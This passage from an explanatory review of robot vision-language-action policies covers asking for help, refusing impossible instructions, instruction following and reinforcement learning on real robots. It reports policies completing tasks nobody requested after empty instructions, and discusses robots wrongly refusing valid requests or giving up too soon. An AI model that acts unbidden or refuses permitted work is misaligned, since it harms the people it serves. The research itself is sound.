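Now suppose the kitchen has two blue mugs. The model might give 0.48 to "pick up the blue mug behind the kettle", 0.35 to "pick up the blue mug on the drying rack" and less than 0.1 to each other option. Two options score above 0.2, so the robot asks which mug the person wants. If the person had originally said "the one by the kettle", the first option might have scored 0.9 and the robot would have picked up that mug without asking.

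### What the guarantee covers

The formal statement is short:

*P*(the right step is in the set) ≥ 1 − *ε*

The guarantee holds even if the language model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, because a worse model produces larger sets of options and so more questions. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still reached its target with that model but asked for help more often.

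Ren and colleagues need several assumptions to extend their guarantee from the right step being in the set to the task being completed. The person must answer correctly, the text given to the language model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must succeed at whatever step it is given. The guarantee does not cover cases where the mug is missing from the description or the gripper drops it.

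The new scenarios also have to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. If a robot is calibrated in an office kitchen and then moved to a family home with different objects and habits, the guarantee no longer applies. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting new examples with the user in the robot's new surroundings. Labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is feasible but would be tedious for most households.

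Even when every assumption holds, 85% is an average over scenarios. The robot could be right 95% of the time about fetching and 50% about cooking. The guarantee also counts all errors equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave and fetching the wrong drink are each one failure, and the permitted 15% could include either.

The true rate also depends on which 400 examples the researchers happen to collect. If they set the threshold for exactly 85%, an unlucky calibration set could leave the true rate at around 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold, so that the true rate is at least 85% with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89%.

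Plans with several steps need another adjustment, because a 15% error rate at each step would accumulate over the plan. Later scenarios also depend on the robot's earlier actions, which breaks the assumption that scenarios are drawn independently. Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by calibrating on whole plans. They score each example plan by the lowest confidence the language model assigns to any of its correct steps. KnowNo then applies the threshold calculated from these scores at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

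### How often does the robot ask?

In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but the planner had been told only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. KnowNo's plans were correct in 76% of 50 trials, and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, those rates were 41% and 38%.

But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. KnowNo still improved on a simpler method that added up the model's uncalibrated probabilities, which asked in every trial. A user who has to answer a question nearly every time may still prefer to sort the food themselves. Much of the ambiguity was deliberate, and a robot that already had information about its user's tastes would presumably ask less.

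In a second experiment, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only about three-quarters of the tasks. In some of the trials it didn't complete, its low-level skills failed, and the calibration hadn't covered those failures.

### Most policies have no way to decline

KnowNo's fifth option lets the planner signal that none of its other options is right. VLAs usually have nothing similar. In imitation learning, every instruction is paired with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy is never trained on an example in which the right response is to do nothing.

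In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in every one of 200 trials. Five of them went on to complete a task nobody had requested, in between 30.5% and 94% of trials. If a speech recogniser drops a sentence, a robot could therefore turn on the stove without being asked.

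The robots also acted when given impossible instructions. When Jang and colleagues told two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy to do things that the robot couldn't do with the objects in the scene, the robot completed some other task in 61% to 73% of trials.

The simplest remedy, telling the policy not to move without a task, failed when Jang and colleagues tried it. They put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, and it stopped none of the six. Hou and colleagues got similarly poor results when they asked eight VLAs to check whether the task was valid before starting. With π0-FAST, a variant of π0, completion of the original task after an impossible or contradictory instruction fell by 21 percentage points, but success on valid tasks fell by 39. The prompt had disrupted the policy in general, though the 21-point drop alone might have looked like caution.

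A language model trained to follow instructions would probably respond better than a VLA to a sentence about not moving. A VLA's later training teaches it to associate sentences with movements, and that training data may contain no similar instruction.

Jang and colleagues also tried a check outside the policy. Before the robot moves, their software generates two action chunks from the same image and random noise, one for the actual instruction and one for an empty string. If the two are nearly identical, the instruction evidently isn't affecting the movement, and the robot stays still. With five of the six policies, this kept the robot still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. The check offers less protection against impossible instructions such as "put the stove in the bowl", because they can still change the movement.

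### Training on impossible instructions

The alternative is to put examples of declining into the training data. Jang and colleagues tried this with one GR00T policy, replacing 15% of the instructions with blanks, neutral remarks or random letters and setting the correct action to no movement. The retrained policy never completed a task on such inputs, and its success on ordinary instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95%, compared with 92.5% for the same training without the replacements. But only one of three training runs produced a policy that reliably kept the arm still. The policy also still started moving when the instruction was impossible, so what it had learned about text that wasn't a task didn't carry over to tasks that couldn't be done.

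Two systems from 2025 were trained directly on impossible tasks. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), a VLA that can answer in words before it moves. Some of its training instructions named a plausible object that wasn't there, like a safe in a scene with only a jar, and the right response was to point this out and suggest the jar. Others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and IVA was supposed to say that there was no elephant and stop. Hsieh and colleagues trained IVA on 800 simulated episodes per task. About 65% of the episodes contained plausible false instructions, in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained absurd ones.

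In tests on nine simulated tasks with 25 episodes each, IVA caught every plausible error. It caught all the absurd ones on seven tasks and 80% of them on the other two. LLARVA, the VLA that IVA is built on, caught none of either kind.

IVA's overall scores need careful interpretation because they average the handling of false instructions with success on valid ones. A system that handled every false instruction perfectly and failed every real task would score 50%, which is higher than LLARVA scored on any of the nine tasks. IVA scored exactly 50% on the jar-closing task because it handled every false instruction correctly but never closed a jar.

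### A reject signal inside the robot

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects a vision-language model to a separate movement policy and adds two special outputs to the model's vocabulary. One means "act" and carries a list of numbers that sets the movement policy's goal. The other means "reject" and sends only zeros, which stops the arm.

To train it, Song and colleagues wrote 14,253 defective instructions for a simulated desk with coloured blocks, a drawer and a lamp, and kept another 159 for testing. They covered six kinds of defect:

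- a colour or texture that isn't in the scene, such as an orange block
- a shape or size that isn't there
- an object that isn't there, such as a computer
- a movement the arm can't make, such as tying a block in a knot
- a dangerous request, such as smashing the lightbulb
- nonsense, such as composing a symphony from the colours of the alphabet

About half of the training instructions combined several changes. The final training mix was 30% defective instructions and 70% ordinary demonstrations.

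In the main test, the robot received one defective instruction and then five ordinary tasks, worded in ways it hadn't seen before. The defective instruction wasn't scored, so it affected the result only if the robot tried to carry it out and disturbed the scene or lost time. Song and colleagues also ran the five tasks without the defective instruction. One of the systems they compared used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to approve or reject each instruction before the same movement policy received it.

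| System | Tasks completed out of five, no defective instruction | After a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o check, then the same policy | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA did best in both columns. The defective instruction reduced performance by 38% for the policy alone, 9% for RationalVLA and 8% for the GPT-4o system, which had no special training to handle such instructions. The reject signal therefore protected the robot about as well as an off-the-shelf check. Most of RationalVLA's lead came from understanding unfamiliar wording.

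Tests on a real arm support the same conclusion. After an impossible instruction, such as lifting a watermelon that wasn't there, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80% of trials, compared with 8% for the GPT-4o system and none for the policy alone. Refusal probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because RationalVLA also led by 85% to 17% in a separate test without impossible instructions. That test included the instruction "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen", and it's unsurprising that a movement policy with a small language encoder didn't recognise the Latin name for watermelon.

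### Refusing too often

A robot that refuses everything never carries out an impossible instruction, so the rate of wrongful refusals matters as much as the rate of correct ones. Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report the rate of wrongful refusals. The nearest evidence is success on valid instructions, where a wrongful refusal would count as a failure but would not be separated from execution errors such as dropped blocks.

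By that measure, neither system seems to refuse valid requests very often. IVA succeeded on 43% of valid instructions, compared with 39% for LLARVA. It did worse than LLARVA on three tasks, but only by two or three episodes out of 25. RationalVLA completed an average of 3.53 out of five tasks with familiar wording, slightly more than the 3.35 its movement policy completed alone. However, both systems had other improvements or changes in training that could have offset the effect of some wrongful refusals, and IVA's low success rate makes such refusals harder to detect.

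Wrongly refusing even a small share of valid requests would also matter more in a home than in these tests, because people seldom ask a robot for something impossible. Suppose that two requests in 100 are impossible, and that a robot refuses both but also refuses 5% of the valid ones. About five of its seven refusals would then be wrong. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of true and false instructions in their data is artificial.

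A robot can also refuse too early. One look at the kitchen counter can't establish that there is no blue mug, because the mug may be in the dishwasher. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies this problem with simulated robots that have to search for objects, some of which aren't there. Giving the robot a "not found" action could make it give up too soon. When the robot is wrong, a suggestion like IVA's does less harm than a refusal, because the person can answer that the mug is in the dishwasher.

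None of these refusals would help with the kettle. A robot can reject Song and colleagues' dangerous requests by understanding the sentence and the scene, because the danger is in the request itself. "Bring me the blue mug" is a reasonable and feasible request, but the danger depends on the path the arm takes to the mug.

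## How can a policy be trained to act on the instruction and the scene in front of it?

In many VLAs, changing the instruction has surprisingly little effect on how the arm moves. A policy might fetch the blue mug when asked for it, but also when asked for the red mug beside it. This policy would get a perfect score on a benchmark that only tests requests for the blue mug.

### What happens when the instruction changes

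*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs on altered LIBERO tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, while moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position lowered it by about 60. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the ten, still succeeded in 81.5% of trials with reworded instructions.

That could mean OpenVLA-OFT understood the new wording. To test this, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. The policy did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up a named object, and got much worse only on long tasks. They then changed the goal from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to carry out the original task.

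Policies may also fail to respond to changes in the scene. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, a policy told to fetch the dressing grasped the soup. When they moved the target object, the arm tended to reach for the object's usual spot. OpenVLA and π0 failed once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from that spot, and π0.5, the successor to π0, failed beyond about 0.4.

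Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, identified which parts of an instruction have an effect by keeping each LIBERO scene unchanged and writing new instructions that the robot could physically carry out there. They tested π0.5 on 40 original tasks and 59 new ones, with 20 trials per task.

| What changed | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 93.8% |
| The action | "put the bowl…" became "open the drawer" | 31.7% |
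| The object | "bowl" became "ramekin" | 29.3% |
| Which of two similar objects | the bowl by the ramekin became the bowl by the plate | 11.0% |
| The destination | "on the plate" became "on the stove" | 0% |

The policy failed all 260 trials with a new destination. With a new object, success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. Hou and Zhao suggest the policy did well when the new instruction happened to match a pattern from training.

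Recent scores on reworded instructions look much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the language part of LIBERO-Plus. But rewording leaves the task the same, so a policy that ignores the words can still succeed. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on the part of LIBERO-PRO where the task itself changes, and it succeeded in only 6.8% of trials.

The words of an instruction do have some effect on a policy. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) corrupted instructions and traced the effect inside the action heads of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted little to rephrasing or to mentions of objects that weren't there, but strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to changed directions. However, a strong internal reaction doesn't mean that the robot does the right thing. All six policies that Jang and colleagues tested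 started moving when the instruction was empty.

### Why policies learn to ignore the words

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the problem with Bayes' rule. For an image *o*, an instruction *l* and an action *a*:

*P*(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *o*) × *P*(*l* | *a*, *o*)

The probability of an action given the image and the instruction is proportional to the product of two factors, how likely the action is given the image alone and how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the robot picked up the blue mug in 98% of the demonstrations at this counter and the red one in the other 2%. "Bring me the red mug" then has to fit picking up the red mug 49 times as well as picking up the blue one for the two actions to be equally likely. A model that understood the sentence would easily favor the red mug by that much, but these demonstrations provide little training signal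 for learning the difference.

Many datasets are even more lopsided. LIBERO usually has one task per table layout, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. Hou and Zhao also cite an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with them.

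A policy can also respond to a word for the wrong reason. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the red object was at the bottom during training, and the policies learned to associate "red" with moving down. When the red object was at the top, the word biased the arm's movement in the wrong direction.

Hou and Zhao tried training π0.5 on more varied instructions. Training on 56 demonstrations of one new task raised its success rate on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%, but when they mixed in all 40 original tasks, it reached only 4%. These results suggest that adding a few varied examples to a large, repetitive dataset isn't enough, though a larger training run might do better, since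 they adjusted only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card.

### Protecting what the model already knew

The vision-language model inside a VLA could distinguish a red mug from a blue one before it was trained on robot data. Training on movements can damage that ability. The action head starts with random weights, so its first outputs are meaningless. Training computes corrections, called gradients, from the action head's errors and passes them back through the whole network, including the parts that recognise mugs.

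*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) blocks those gradients where the action head connects to the vision-language model. The head can still use the model's features, but its errors can no longer change them. To teach the model about robots, the method also trains it to predict each recorded chunk as a series of discrete codes, the same way it predicts words, while continuing to train it on ordinary images and text. When the robot runs, only the action head generates the movement, which avoids the delay of generating the codes.

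Freezing the vision-language model completely would also protect its knowledge. Driess and colleagues tried this and got 0% performance, because training on web images and text hadn't given the model the features a robot needs.

In one test, when told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead, while the insulated policy took the spoon. The insulated policy also did best at putting named items into a drawer in a place not seen during training, where letting the gradients through made the robot worse at following instructions. On a table-clearing task, however, a policy trained without blocking the gradients followed instructions well as long as its training included ordinary images and text. That extra data was also particularly important for objects the robot had never handled.

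This is good evidence that insulation reduces wrong-target actions, but it doesn't cover impossible movements, which Driess and colleagues didn't count. They also write that language following is "still far from perfect", probably because correlations in the training data remain. Results from π0.5 support that explanation. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), its two-stage training already preserved language following better than π0's did, yet the model failed all of Hou and Zhao's trials with a new destination.

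Insulation can preserve only what the original model already knows, which may not include a good understanding of movement. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions about which robot action caused a change, or what an action would lead to. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%, compared with 95.6% for people. Newer models may do considerably better.

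### Tying words to located objects

Insulation leaves the network to connect "blue mug" with the right part of the image on its own. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) adds an explicit step for this. A vision-language model first turns the instruction into a short goal such as "grasp blue mug". An object detector finds the items in the scene, and another component locates them in three dimensions. The system then compares each object with the goal to give it a weight, and combines the weighted objects into a single list of numbers. The policy receives this list instead of the original instruction.

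Training needs to know which object each goal refers to, and nobody labels this by hand. Darabi and Trivedi take the object closest to the gripper at the end of that part of the demonstration. They then train the system to make the goal's representation *q* more similar to the right object's representation *k*⁺ than to any other object's:

loss = −log [exp(sim(*q*, *k*⁺)/*τ*) / Σ exp(sim(*q*, *kᵢ*)/*τ*)]

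Here sim measures similarity, *τ* sets how sharply the loss separates similar objects (it is unrelated to the *τ* in flow matching), and the sum is over all objects.

The weights also show when an instruction is ambiguous. If one mug gets a weight of 0.97 and another gets 0.03, the entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, is about 0.13. If two blue mugs get 0.5 each, the entropy is about 0.69. When the entropy is high, the robot asks for clarification.

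With eight objects to choose from, the system ranked the right one first 71% of the time, versus 41% for the comparison system. On deliberately ambiguous instructions such as "pick up the block", it asked for clarification 81% of the time, versus 9%, and it did no worse on clear instructions. These results are directly relevant to wrong-target actions, whereas the rise from 30.3% to 71.5% that Darabi and Trivedi report on LIBERO-Plus measures success when the arm starts from an unusual position.

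A 29% error rate in choosing the object would still be a serious problem in a kitchen. Darabi and Trivedi's mathematical analysis assumes that the camera image affects the movement only through the chosen object, but their policy still receives the image alongside that object, so it could in principle learn the old shortcut again.

### Penalising movements that pass too close

None of this keeps the arm away from the kettle, because imitation training doesn't measure how close the arm gets to obstacles. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (Wei, Wu and Haghbayan, 2026) adds a penalty for getting too close.

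During training, a geometric model of the arm converts each predicted chunk into the positions of the arm's segments at every moment. The software then calculates the clearance *d* between each segment and a box around the obstacle. If *d* is less than a safety margin *δ*, the penalty is (*δ* − *d*)², averaged over all the segments and moments that break the margin. With a margin of 10 centimetres, an elbow that passes 4 centimetres from the kettle adds 0.06² = 0.0036, and one that passes 12 centimetres away adds nothing. The total loss is:

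loss = imitation error + *λ* × clearance penalty

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The policy never receives the obstacle's measurements when it runs. It has to judge the distance from camera images.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a cube near an obstacle. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter diffusion-based VLA with and without the penalty, then moved the obstacle to a quite different position where it was still in the way. They counted a trial as a safe success if the arm stayed more than 2 centimetres from the obstacle and the hand finished within 10 centimetres of the target.

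| Demonstrations | Training | Clearance under 2 cm | Finished within 10 cm | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Imitation only | 46% | 15% | 8% |
| 40 | With penalty | 30% | 38% | 29% |
| 120 | Imitation only | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| 120 | With penalty | 27% | 26% | 23% |

With 40 demonstrations, the policy trained with the penalty stayed further from the obstacle and also reached the target more often, so it wasn't safer simply because it was more hesitant. Wei and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps the policy learn how the arm, the obstacle and the images relate to each other. With 120 demonstrations, the advantage was small and the margins of error overlapped.

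A stronger penalty can make the policy too cautious. With a 15-centimetre margin and four times the weight, the arm came within 2 centimetres of the obstacle in only 13% of trials, but safe success was 18%. With a 10-centimetre margin and the same weight, safe success was 30%.

This is the closest any of these methods comes to measuring action hallucination, but "clearance under 2 cm" includes both near misses and collisions, and a 30% rate is far too high for a kettle of boiling water. The experiment also covered only one kind of obstacle. The penalty concerns where the arm goes, so it can't help the robot choose between two mugs. It also doesn't account for heat unless someone sets a wider margin for hot objects.

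### Does written reasoning govern the movement?

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move. Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, alternates between text and actions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build these policies. The action head may generate the same movement whatever the text contains, even though writing "the kettle is in the way, so I will go over it" makes a robot seem easier to trust.

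In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they trained π0.5 with two existing kinds of text: detailed reasoning about the scene and short descriptions of the current step. The action head's attention, a measure of how much each input contributes inside the network, went mostly to the image and very little to the text. They suggest the text was redundant because the policy could usually predict it from the image and the instruction.

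Their own text explains the next movement by its intended effect. It has seven parts, which for the mug might be:

- **State:** the blue mug is behind the kettle.
- **Cause:** the kettle blocks the direct path.
- **Consequence:** reaching straight ahead would hit the kettle.
- **Effect:** the gripper should end up above the mug.
- **Action:** lift the gripper and move it over the kettle.
- **Avoid:** touching the kettle.
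- **Completion:** the robot is not holding the mug yet.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues had a vision-language model write such explanations at 1.2 million points across about 75,000 existing demonstrations. They then trained the policy to produce the recorded movement from the image, the instruction and the explanation.

This wasn't enough for π0.5. When they gave the trained policy conflicting explanations for the same image, its movements changed little. They therefore replaced about 5% of the explanations with ones that contradicted the demonstration and penalised the policy for making the demonstrated movement anyway:

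penalty = max(0, *m* − *d*)²

where *d* is the average difference between the policy's movement and the demonstrated one, and *m* is the smallest difference that avoids a penalty. A larger model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already responded to conflicting explanations without this step.

On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 45.3% with the default instructions and from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague ones. The project page for *ARC* reports a much larger gain on a real robot, from 9.5% to 91.7%. That test used 28 tasks chosen to require reasoning, such as finding a hidden object or leaving out an excluded one, so the figure doesn't show how well the robot would do on everyday tasks.

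In these tests, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the policy's explanations from the camera images while the robot moves, about once a second in one real-robot trial. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use an outside model because the policy's built-in language component was less reliable at writing explanations than at using them. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the robot a capable planner. That would explain why success was almost the same with vague, default and specific instructions. But the planner can only help if the policy acts on its text, so the higher success rates are also evidence that the text affects the movement.

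They are weaker evidence that the movement matches the text. The penalty trains π0.5 not to repeat the demonstration when the explanation contradicts it, but doesn't specify what the policy should do instead. If the text changes from the blue mug to the red one, the policy can avoid the penalty by reaching for neither. A more direct test would swap the mugs in the text and count how often the arm goes to the other mug. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) instead selects training explanations by how well they help predict the action.

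ARC's main results are success rates. Many of the tasks depend on picking the right object, so these results suggest fewer wrong-target actions, but they don't show whether the arm collides with things less often. An instruction like "avoid touching the kettle" helps only if the policy has learned how far to keep the arm's elbow from the kettle.

### Suppressing the features behind empty grasps

Even if the robot aims for the right mug, it may close its gripper too early and carry on as if it had the mug. Lee and colleagues distinguish three forms of state hallucination:

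- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the object.
- In a transport hallucination, the closed, empty gripper travels towards the destination.
- In a place hallucination, the empty gripper opens there.

A grasp that touches the mug and slips doesn't count, and none of the three has to be an infeasible movement.

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how active each feature was in three kinds of trial: failures with a state hallucination, other failures, and successes without a state hallucination. A feature's hallucination score is its average activity in the first kind minus the mean of its averages in the other two. If those averages are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the score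 is 0.7.

They then retrained the policy to weaken the features most closely linked to hallucination and strengthen those linked to success. They tested the method on OpenVLA and π0.5, in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points, and the success rate rose by 22.1. The two changes are similar in size, which suggests that many trials that would have ended with an empty gripper succeeded instead.

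The retrained policies kept 89% of their earlier successes. A policy that had succeeded in 50 of 100 trials would now fail about five or six of those 50 and succeed in about 28 of the 50 it had failed. This is an improvement overall, but a household might not welcome a robot that starts failing at a task it used to do well.

Zhao and colleagues changed a policy's internal activity without retraining it. They covered the target object in the image and measured how much the activity changed at each layer of π0.5. The effect grew through the middle layers and faded near the output, so they carried some of the earlier layers' updates forward into the last third of the network. On changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO, π0.5's success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, which suggests fewer wrong-target actions. The method barely helped GR00T N1.5, which went from 6.0% to 6.8%, and π0.5 did slightly worse when objects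 had swapped places.

Demonstrations rarely contain an empty grasp, so Lee and colleagues needed the policy's failed trials to find the features responsible. But their retraining only turns features up or down, and doesn't teach the arm what to do after missing the mug, such as opening the gripper and trying again.

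## How does reinforcement learning on a real robot correct a policy's mistakes?

A robot's own trials include mistakes that rarely appear in its demonstrations, such as the gripper missing the mug and closing beside it. The recording of such a trial contains the policy's error, what the arm did next, and whether the mug eventually reached the table.

A recording of a trial doesn't alone show which movements are worth repeating. Amin and colleagues point out that a policy that simply copied its own trials would keep making the same mistakes. They describe two ways to learn from a bad trial. A person can take over and show the robot how to recover, or training can use the trial's outcome to work out which of the robot's own actions helped.

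Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), does both. The company introduced it in November 2025 to train π*0.6.

A robot's mistake may not cause a failure until much later, which makes it hard to tell which action to correct. For example, an espresso robot may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a slightly wrong angle. It then fails to lock the portafilter into the machine, so the insertion looks like the mistake even though the bad grasp caused the failure. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and RECAP uses a value function to deal with it.

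### A round of practice

Amin and colleagues start with a policy pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then train it on demonstrations of the task they want it to master. After that, they run one or more rounds of practice:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some trials it works alone, and in others an expert watches and can take over by remote control. A person records whether each trial succeeded.
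2. The researchers train the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. They use the value function to label the robot's actions as good or bad, and train the policy on the labelled data.

Each round starts from the pretrained networks rather than the previous round's, because this kept the policy from drifting over several rounds. Training took about 200 hours per round on average on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

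The interventions are mainly useful for large mistakes. They show the policy how to get out of situations it actually gets into. But people don't always take over at the right moment, and taking over mid-movement disrupts the task. Interventions also do little to make the policy faster. When one of the laundry policies became almost as fast as the expert, Amin and colleagues found it hard to give corrections at all and relied on the robot's own trials.

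### Scoring a trial

RECAP uses the same reward for every task:

- 0 at the last step of a successful trial
- −*C* at the last step of a failed trial, where *C* is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

If a trial succeeds, the rewards from any step to the end add up to minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this total from the robot's observations and the instruction. Amin and colleagues scale the predictions by the task's maximum length so they lie between −1 and 0. On a task with a limit of 1,000 steps, a value of −0.40 means the robot is about 400 steps from finishing.

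The value function is a vision-language model, though smaller than the policy. It divides the range of possible totals into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each, which helps when a trial could succeed or fail. Suppose the gripper has caught the mug by the edge of its rim. The value function might give an 80% probability to −0.30, for a normal delivery, and 20% to −1, for a failure. The value is the average of these two totals, weighted by their probabilities, which is −0.44.

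### Calculating the advantage

The advantage compares the value now with the value 50 steps later, and subtracts the cost of the time in between:

*A* = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + *V*(50 steps later) − *V*(now)

Fifty steps take one second on this robot. On the 1,000-step task, each step costs 0.001 after scaling, so 50 steps cost 0.05. If the value is −0.40 as the gripper approaches the mug, the next second could go like this:

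| What happens | New value | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper gets a firm hold on the mug | −0.30 | −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 | +0.05 |
| The approach continues at the predicted pace | −0.35 | −0.05 − 0.35 + 0.40 | 0 |
| The mug slips and rolls away | −0.45 | −0.05 − 0.45 + 0.40 | −0.10 |

With the firm hold, the robot has used 50 steps and is 100 steps closer to finishing, so it is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. After the slip, it has used 50 steps and is 50 steps further from finishing, so it is 100 steps behind.

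The slip has a negative advantage even if the robot then picks up the mug and delivers it. Amin and colleagues give the example of a laundry trial in which the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had just folded. The robot refolded the shirt and the trial succeeded, but the value function still marked the swing as a mistake. Judging every action by the final outcome would have counted the swing as part of a good trial.

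RECAP then converts each advantage to one of two phrases, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", using a threshold other than zero. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the practice trials counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% did. The firm hold in the example, at +0.05, could therefore get either label. A person's corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

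### Asking for good actions

The policy trains on all of this data, good and bad, and receives the phrase as extra text alongside the instruction. It learns which movements go with each phrase. When the robot is working, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive", and the policy generates the kind of movement it learned to associate with that phrase. The robot no longer needs the value function, so RECAP doesn't slow it down.

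Suppose the policy picks up the mug by the handle in 60 of 100 trials and by the rim in the other 40. If 70% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps count as positive, there are 42 positive handle grasps and eight positive rim grasps. A policy that has learned these proportions will use the handle 84% of the time (42 out of 50) when prompted for a positive action.

The preference can also be made stronger without more training. Amin and colleagues leave the phrase out 30% of the time during training, so the policy also learns what it would do without one. They can then combine the two behaviours:

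new probability ∝ *P*(action) × [*P*(action | positive) / *P*(action)]^*β*

The robot still uses the handle 84% of the time with *β* = 1, and about 95% of the time with *β* = 2. Amin and colleagues keep *β* moderate because high values push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make the robot overly aggressive.

In both cases, the robot is mostly choosing among actions that it or its supervisors have already tried. If neither has ever turned the mug round to reach its handle, the data contains no example of that to label as positive. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as "largely greedy" because it relies on the policy's randomness and on human interventions to find anything new.

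### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a pair of robot arms with three cameras. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The last column of the table compares the final policy with the one that learned the task only from demonstrations.

| Task | What counted as success | Practice trials | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
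| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, without interventions | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 without interventions, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds, without critical mistakes such as spilling coffee | 414 without interventions, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
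| Cardboard boxes | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 without interventions and 360 with | Throughput fell at first, then doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Outside the tests, the robot also made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a home it hadn't been in before, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate maker.

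These are substantial improvements in success and speed on difficult tasks, but not necessarily in safety. Most of the remaining failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time, which is harmless, so halving the failure rate may have prevented many delays but few accidents. Amin and colleagues also tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so the success rates don't show how well it would do in a different kitchen or factory.

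The robot's own practice and human coaching both contributed to the policy's improvement. When Amin and colleagues trained a laundry policy on demonstrations and interventions but left out the trials in which the robot worked alone, the policy did worse than one trained with the full method. They found that the relative usefulness of practice and coaching depended on the task.

### Why not use a standard RL algorithm?

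Many RL systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which in small steps makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO requires the probability the policy assigned to each action. A flow-matching policy doesn't provide this probability directly because it produces an action by gradually refining noise, so researchers have to approximate it.

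Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids the problem by imitating the recorded actions and giving more weight to those with a high advantage. But bad actions get so little weight that the policy learns almost nothing from them.

Amin and colleagues trained policies with AWR and PPO on the T-shirt data they had collected for RECAP. Neither policy was much better than the one that had learned the task only from demonstrations, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR produced a reasonably reliable but slow policy. PPO was stable only when the researchers restricted it to very small changes, and then it learned little.

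This is a fair test of how to use a fixed batch of trials from a real robot, but it is weaker evidence about PPO in general. PPO normally collects new trials after every small update, which is much easier in simulation and would be far too slow on a physical robot.

### Removing one particular mistake

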